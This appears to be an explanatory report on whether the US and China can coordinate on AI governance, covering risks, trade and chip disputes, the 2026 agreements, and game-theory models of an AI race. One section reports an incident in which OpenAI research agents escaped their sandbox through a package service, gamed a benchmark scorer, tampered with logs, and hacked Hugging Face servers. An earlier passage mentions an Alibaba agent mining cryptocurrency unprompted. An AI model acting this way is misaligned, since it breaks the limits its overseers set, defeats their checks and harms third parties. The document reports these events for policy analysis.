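# Can the United States and China coordinate AI governance despite low trust, and what could come first?

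## What is there to coordinate, and why is trust low?

AI governance is the laws, technical standards and agreements that governments and companies use to try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is national, but agreements between countries depend heavily on the United States and China, which make the world's most powerful AI models. China is slightly behind at the cutting edge, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The US companies are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (the GLM models) and the e-commerce group Alibaba.

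The leading American AI companies keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access, while Chinese companies mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese models account for about 60% of the text that US companies process on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Both industries need compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. American companies design most of the best chips for it, and Taiwanese factories make them.

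### Four dangers

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, and they fail to notice or cannot stop it. Mild cases are a nuisance, such as the Alibaba coding agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to, which the company disclosed in 2025. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) lists this episode among China's own scares. The extreme case is human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes the figure with some caution, since it is one expert's personal estimate.

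Criminals or terrorists could use a capable model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, even if the model stays under human control. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it withheld the model from the public. A month later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China should produce best practices for keeping such models from "nonstate actors". That is harder when a developer publishes a model's weights. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that the developer cannot then take the model back, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

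The military danger is that an AI system makes or hurries a decision to use force, and that the other side misreads the result. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* treats that statement as a possible starting point for talks on other military uses of AI, which neither government has found easy to discuss.

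Finally, AI could automate AI research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, each generation speeds up the next, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this had begun across the industry and that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has told state media that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. The end point that people worry about is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for AI in general, which is a much wider sense.)

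This last danger has a strategic side that the others mostly lack. If officials believe that the first country to automate AI research will gain a decisive advantage, they have reason to race and to fear a rival who seems close. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that uncertainty about who is ahead could by itself prompt cyber or physical attacks on data centers, though this is a hypothetical scenario with no actual case to support it so far.

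### What governments could agree to do

Coordination can require very little of a government or a great deal. In the weakest form, an exchange of views, officials describe how they test models and what worries them, without promising anything. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official talks to stay at this level for now, with neither side trading concessions (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Experts outside government hold similar conversations, which diplomats call Track 2 dialogue, or Track 1.5 when officials also attend.

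A promise to warn the other government of a serious AI incident is a slightly larger commitment. A warning line is a confidence-building measure, which is a limited step, like a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without restricting any technology. Washington proposed a warning line in September 2026, and the two governments agreed that month to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

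Shared standards go further because both countries would hold their companies to the same tests before a release. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, told Reuters that in an ideal world the two countries would adopt such standards and set red lines for the most advanced open models.

The next area for coordination is limits on use, which forbid certain applications without restricting the technology itself. The nuclear statement is a step toward such a limit, though MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's.

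The strongest form of coordination is limits on development, where a government restricts how capable its companies' models may become, or how quickly. Much of the 2026 debate concerns one version, pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

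The stronger the form of coordination, the more a government can lose if the other side cheats. It loses little if the other delegation lies during an exchange of views. But if it slows its own companies while a rival secretly presses on, it could lose its lead. Stronger forms therefore need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

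Until July 2026, the case for coordinating on loss of control rested mostly on laboratory tests and forecasts. That month, a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by running software themselves, each inside a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). For many of these tasks, OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and no way to talk to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents communicated anyway by leaving files for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and that they exploited the same service to reach the internet.

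OpenAI had chances to notice. One of its teams saw an agent using the board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed its tests before it understood what the board meant.

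One test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. On July 8 an agent stuck on one of these tasks started a new board, and others soon found it. OpenAI later asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a general method for producing the answers without solving the tasks. They then spent most of the following days trying to hide the cheating from the automatic scorer. Agents tried to tamper with logs, and some recruited "sacrificial" peers to end their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer responded.

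The attack on Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts a public library of AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. Of roughly 1,200 agents on the board, 700 joined in. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this helped them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a model had reached its answer.

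Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19. By the end of that day, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On July 20 the company connected its agents to the attack, and on July 21 it said so publicly, about a week after the breach. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) ranks this delay among the main findings.

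The outside investigation covered only July 7 to 13, and its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security damage. The investigators found that the agents' actions rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people, as opposed to the scorer. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small, and OpenAI had been running the models with weaker safeguards than its public products.

The incident still moved the debate. No human had ordered the attack, and the developer had missed it while it was happening. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could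 slow development. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for pacing. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. This is his extrapolation, which the investigators did not test.

Two details of the attack matter for relations with China. First, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with American models, but their safety filters blocked the malicious code, so it turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, takes this as evidence that sorting models into safe and dangerous by country of origin can hurt American security. Second, for the five days between the two companies' announcements, the public did not know whose agents were responsible. The attacker and victim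 were both American, but if the servers had belonged to a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had to guess whether the attack was an accident or an American operation.

### Sources of distrust

Export controls on chips are the oldest grievance that directly concerns AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Washington later revised the performance thresholds, blacklisted many more Chinese companies, and in April 2025 banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, according to a mid-2025 Cairo Review essay that is hostile to the policy. The United States argues that advanced compute is a national security matter because an authoritarian rival could put it to military use or develop the most powerful AI first. American officials also suspect evasion, and the Commerce Department has been investigating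 whether Moonshot and others gained illegal access to restricted chips. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy. In May 2025 Washington issued guidance against using chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and China called it discriminatory, according to Bloomberg's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025).

China's leverage comes from rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. It responded to the American controls by restricting these and other critical minerals, and electric car makers were among the first to face stoppages. Beijing presents the restrictions as a response, while American officials say China uses its position as a supplier as a threat and then delivers late. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, Bessent said he expected China "to fully meet its commitments on rare earths",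 according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*.

The newest dispute is over distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In an April 2026 memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused mostly China-based groups of doing this through networks of proxy accounts. In July US officials said that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. On September 8 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the charge "groundless". Its commerce ministry defended distillation as ordinary industry practice and threatened to retaliate against penalties.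 According to a summary by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the ministry had already criticized the talk of sanctions as a double standard and "AI hegemonism". Much of the dispute is therefore about whether distillation is theft. Opinion in Washington is also divided. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the leading American labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

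Espionage predates AI, but AI has intensified it. American officials allege that China sends spies even to Track 2 meetings. Anthropic said in September that users from China's armed forces and defense companies had entered weapons plans and surveillance data into Claude. Days later Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, published an essay warning that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons, and that "hostile forces" were spreading political rumors with AI-generated content. China has some reason to be uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic gave selected organizations in 15 countries access to it so that they could repair their software, but included no Chinese institution and turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. President Donald Trump said "We do things to them too" when asked about alleged Chinese meddling in the 2020 election.

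Taiwan ties the chip dispute to the risk of war. Beijing regards the self-governing island as its territory and objects to American support for it, while Washington opposes any attempt to take it by force. The island also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review's essay suggests that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing human-level AI on Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not.

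The two countries are also in a trade war. In April 2025 they raised tariffs on each other above 100%, then cut them under a truce that has held unevenly. Shortly before Xi's September 2026 visit, the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as security threats, and a person close to the talks told Axios that China "has continued to escalate and cause chaos".

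These quarrels shape how each government receives safety proposals. In an essay on September 12, Amodei called for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Chinese state media denounced the proposed slowdown as a ploy to delay China. Trump also rejected it, arguing that the United States was ahead and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins".

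## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Their presidents had also affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and an American official says that in November they extended this principle to other military decisions. None of this limits what a company in either country may build or release.

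### Geneva and Lima, 2024

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official talks to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

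Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons six months later in Lima, but did not define human control. It is therefore unclear whether the statement allows an AI system that filters early-warning data or ranks a president's options. Still, both governments published the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it. Some of the 2026 commitments are less well documented.

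### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Washington hoped to use Trump's May visit to Beijing to launch a dialogue and set up a formal way to communicate about AI, according to Fudan University. Before the visit, a Chinese spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about arrangements for it.

Afterwards the two governments described the result differently. Bessent said that they would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. MacCarthy and Schonander treat this as a significant and neglected outcome of the summit. On May 19, in response to a reporter's question, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, and said that the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. His statement, as carried in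 Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention a protocol or nonstate actors.

In May, the two governments confirmed only that they would talk. Guo neither endorsed nor rejected the specific purpose of Bessent's protocol, and the protocol does not appear in the list of results that China published in September.

In July, four people told Reuters that Bessent would lead AI talks with China in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier AI model." China's September list does not define that term either.

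### An American proposal in September

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20, four days before the presidents' talks in Washington. He proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving out export controls removed the most likely source of disagreement, but it also meant China could not expect them to be eased in return for agreeing.

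The AI talks took place alongside the eighth round of trade negotiations. On September 24 China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, which suggests that Beijing was not counting the 2024 talks in Geneva. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, but the American lead in 2026 was the Treasury secretary, whose main business with He was tariffs. Linking AI to trade gives it a place in a negotiation that both presidents follow closely, though a trade dispute could also disrupt the AI talks.

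### The two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit ran from September 23 to 25. On the last afternoon, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that Friday night in Washington, the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list on Saturday in Chinese, as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), and then in English, as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the list's eight items.

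The table compares the passages on AI. The American wording comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
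| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

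The two texts closely match in substance. Both governments promise to exchange views, which is the weakest form of coordination. They also promise a channel, but neither has described how it will be used. The texts differ slightly on dates, since "by November" would have allowed an earlier meeting.

A more revealing difference between the two governments' accounts is the name for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua used the ordinary word for AI throughout, in Chinese and in English. Perhaps Xi agreed to the term as a courtesy to Trump, or perhaps the Americans heard more agreement than he meant to give. The word itself does not matter much for safety, but the discrepancy is a reason for some care with other agreements that only American officials have reported.

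The missing definition matters more because, as Berkowitz notes, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would then have to tell the other. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 memorandum that set up the Washington-Moscow hotline specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, whereas neither September text even names an office.

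The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how much depends on the definition. If the channel covers only threats to national security, as Washington first proposed, the American government might never have used it, since the victim was an American company and the damage was small. On a broader reading the case would qualify, but OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, so Washington could not have sent a warning while the attack was under way. Neither passage on AI requires developers to report incidents to their governments. (How such a channel should work is a question for a later section.)

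### What the presidents and ministers added

According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi also said that the two countries can continue their dialogue, that they should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI "must be kept under human control". The ministry did not present Xi's positions as joint commitments.

After the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to prevent misuse together, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The eight-item list does not include the promise on misuse. Wang also interpreted the presidents' agreed formula for the overall relationship, "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". He said fairness means that neither country seeks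 "unilateral absolute advantage". Trump's stated aim in AI is to stay ahead and win, so the two governments probably understand the formula very differently.

Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". These views limited from the start how far the American side would go in the September agreement.

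The Chinese list ends with a military item, separate from the numbered results, in which the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as ...". Xinhua gives no date for signing. The item does not mention AI, but it could still matter for AI. If an autonomous agent broke into a military network, the officers responsible for the network would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, and they might well use a military line before a civilian one. Neither government has explained how the military and civilian channels would work together.

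### Did the November round take place?

On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning answered neither question and referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Her reply suggests that another part of the government runs the talks.

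A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that time in September had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). This would explain why the September texts contain so little, since Beijing had five days between the American proposal and the end of the state visit.

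The article names three directions for the talks. The two governments could agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen if a government fails to report. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. The writer argues that the reporting system cannot remain a verbal arrangement. The article is commentary close to the Chinese state, not an official agenda, but its proposal on incident reporting would fill the main gap in the September agreement.

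Bessent set out the American expectations on November 10, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to share best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people's judgment "firmly in command" of AI. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The phrase "best practices" was already in use in May, but it now referred to testing and human judgment. Each government could learn from the other's practices without being obliged to adopt them.

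Bessent also described the channel more narrowly than the September texts had. Each government would use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would therefore depend on self-reporting. A government that noticed a dangerous model from the other country could presumably use the channel to ask about it, but nothing Bessent described would oblige the other government to answer.

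On November 17, two days before the presidents met again, EconoTimes still listed the talks as due. It is unclear whether they took place before the end of the month and, if so, who attended. The two governments may count the discussions around the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the meeting there would advance the dialogue. There is no public evidence so far that the channel is working, and in November Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish one. Public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

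### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump opened by crediting the Board of Trade, which the two presidents had agreed to form in May, with bringing "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*).

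A day later, Bessent gave the news on AI. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). The wording quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes.

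If both presidents meant it, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It would extend to drones, missile defense, cyber operations and the choice of targets. But it requires less, because Bessent spoke of human involvement rather than the human control the presidents described in Lima. An officer who approves a target list that a model drew up in seconds is involved. Arguably, so is an officer who switches on an autonomous defense system in the morning and leaves it to fire by itself. American policy already allowed such systems, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. On a loose reading, both armed forces could accept the Shenzhen understanding without changing anything they do.

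It is unclear whether Beijing has confirmed the claim. It is plausible, because Xi had already said in September that AI must remain under human control, and because China made the nuclear commitment in 2024. But the only public evidence is one American official's spoken summary of a private conversation. Without a published text, it is hard to say whether Xi agreed to a rule or expressed a general sentiment, or whether he had the same range of military decisions in mind.

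The two presidents may meet once more this year. In May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) counted the G20 summit in Miami in December as a likely fourth meeting of 2026, and in September each president said he intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. It is unclear whether AI will be on their agenda in Miami. The G20 itself is unlikely to produce new rules, since Washington has asked the group not to govern AI.

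### Is any of it binding?

The two governments have probably not made a treaty or other binding agreement on AI. Such an agreement needs some sign that they meant to take on legal duties, such as a common text with obligations and a date on which it takes effect. The Lima statement affirms a principle. In September each government published its own summary of the results, which commits the two countries to an exchange of views and a channel without rules. Kelly and colleagues wrote before the fact sheet appeared, but their judgment that the summit produced no formal AI agreement still looks right.

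The military memorandum would be more formal, but governments often choose a memorandum of understanding because it records intentions without creating legal duties. How far this one would bind the two governments would depend on wording that neither has published.

The promises that would affect AI developers most directly are the least formal. The protocol on nonstate actors, the exchange of testing methods and the Shenzhen understanding all rest on Bessent's remarks, and Wang's promise of joint efforts to prevent misuse rests on a press briefing. Either government could let any of these lapse without breaking a legal obligation, and in most cases without contradicting anything it has published. The only date attached to the AI commitments in China's September list, November 2026, has passed.

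## Would an agreement leave both countries better off?

Neither government gave up much in the commitments of 2026. A limit on frontier AI development would require both to give something up, so it would have to bring a benefit that neither could get alone. Whether it would do so depends mainly on how likely AI is to cause a disaster that hits both countries and how much a country could gain by cheating.

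### The arguments

Supporters of an agreement say that some AI disasters would hurt both countries and that neither can prevent them alone. If a Chinese company lost control of a system that could copy itself from server to server, American caution would do little to protect the United States, and the same is true in reverse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that the two countries have "a vital interest in averting an ASI [artificial superintelligence] race". Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

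A country that pauses AI development alone gains little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

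Opponents reply that the gain from cheating is too large for any promise to hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes his remark and disputes it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned in October 2025 that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the think tank's warning as typical of the opposition. But this warning is about the United States pausing alone, so it counts against a joint agreement only if China would cheat and get away with it.

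Restraint also means giving up benefits, even if nobody cheats. Better AI could speed up medical research and raise productivity, so delaying it would also harm people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections might expose sensitive information. The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Companies could keep using such models but could not train another on that scale.

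A lighter agreement would require both countries to give up far less. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in working with China on AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development. This is a good argument for incident warnings and shared testing methods, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the two countries should limit development.

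### An illustrative example

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show where the two camps disagree. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. They show how good each outcome is for one country, and the other country faces the same payoffs.

| | The other country restrains itself | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
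| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

Each country does best here when both hold back, because that makes a disaster least likely. Racing while the other holds back is slightly worse, since it brings a lead but also a greater risk of disaster. Holding back while the other races is worst, because the country falls behind and still faces whatever its rival builds.

Let p be the chance that the other country restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when 4p exceeds 3p + 2(1 − p), which requires p to exceed 2/3. A government that puts that chance at 60% will therefore race. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome but will race unless it is confident enough that the other will restrain itself.

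Now suppose that each country can detect cheating early and resume its own development before it falls far behind. If this raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. Neither government has become more trustworthy, but each needs much less trust. (How a country could detect cheating is a question for a later section.)

Finally, suppose the payoff for restraining alone is 0 again, but racing alone is worth 5 because the winner would dominate for decades. Restraint would be the better choice only if p exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. Each country should therefore race whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making it safer to restrain alone doesn't solve it, because a country would still cheat even if it were certain that its rival would restrain itself.

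Detection can also help by reducing what a cheater gains. In the model from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the first country to break an agreement has only about an even chance of winning the race that follows if the other country notices quickly. In the example, if detection cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3.5, restraint would again be the better choice, but only for a country more than 80% confident that the other would also show restraint.

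The calculation should also include the benefits both countries give up. If longer waits for new medicines lower the payoff from mutual restraint from 4 to 3.5, the level of trust needed rises from 2/3 to 4/5. If the payoff falls to 3 or below, no level of trust is enough. This is a reason to prefer agreements that restrict only the most dangerous work.

Two people can agree about how far to trust Beijing and still disagree about whether an agreement is worthwhile, because they assume different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down to improve safety loses security whenever its rival continues. But the formula has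 no term for a disaster that harms both countries, and the prisoner's dilemma largely results from that omission. The paper justifies the omission by calling strategic defeat an immediate risk and misaligned AI a prospective one. Governments may well think this way, but a later danger is not necessarily smaller.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) compare the benefit of being first with the perceived risk of hurrying. Countries tend to accelerate when the benefit is greater. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

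### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis worked out much of this reasoning for conventional and nuclear arms. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) begins with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself, and then nobody eats well. The hunters' preferences are in the same order as those in the first version of the example above.

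States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended. Similarly, the United States intends its chip controls as protection, but China sees them as an attack on its economy. Each side can then take the other's reaction as proof of hostility.

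Jervis also shows how a government can persuade itself to enter a race. In 1903 a British army memorandum on a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. It recommended building, but left out the possibility that neither country would build. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" has the same gap, since it compares an American victory with a Chinese one and leaves out mutual restraint.

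Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that expects a single betrayal to ruin it must act at the first ambiguous sign. The debate over the hydrogen bomb centered on whether the United States could survive falling behind. Opponents of a crash program thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain". People now disagree about AI in the same way, with some thinking a six-month Chinese lead would be tolerable and others thinking it would be decisive.

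His analysis doesn't always support restraint. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may not last. A state can also mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbor, as Britain did with Hitler. The security dilemma explains why two countries might race even if both would be content with the status quo, but it doesn't establish that the United States and China are both content with it.

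### A model of the race

Mutual fear can also make the technology more dangerous, as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

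Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team reduces its precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer outweighs the extra risk. With n teams, this happens at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that safety level. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1, where cutting corners can make up for any lack of skill.

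| Chance of disaster when µ = 1 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every column. A higher µ, which means skill matters more, also lowers it because teams gain less from skimping on safety. Adding teams raises the risk here, but it can lower the risk when skill matters more and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

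Surprisingly, the danger increases when every team knows every other team's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to full safety. A leader with a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival (an enmity of 1) would accept a 70% chance of disaster. It would take more care if it didn't know how close the rival was.

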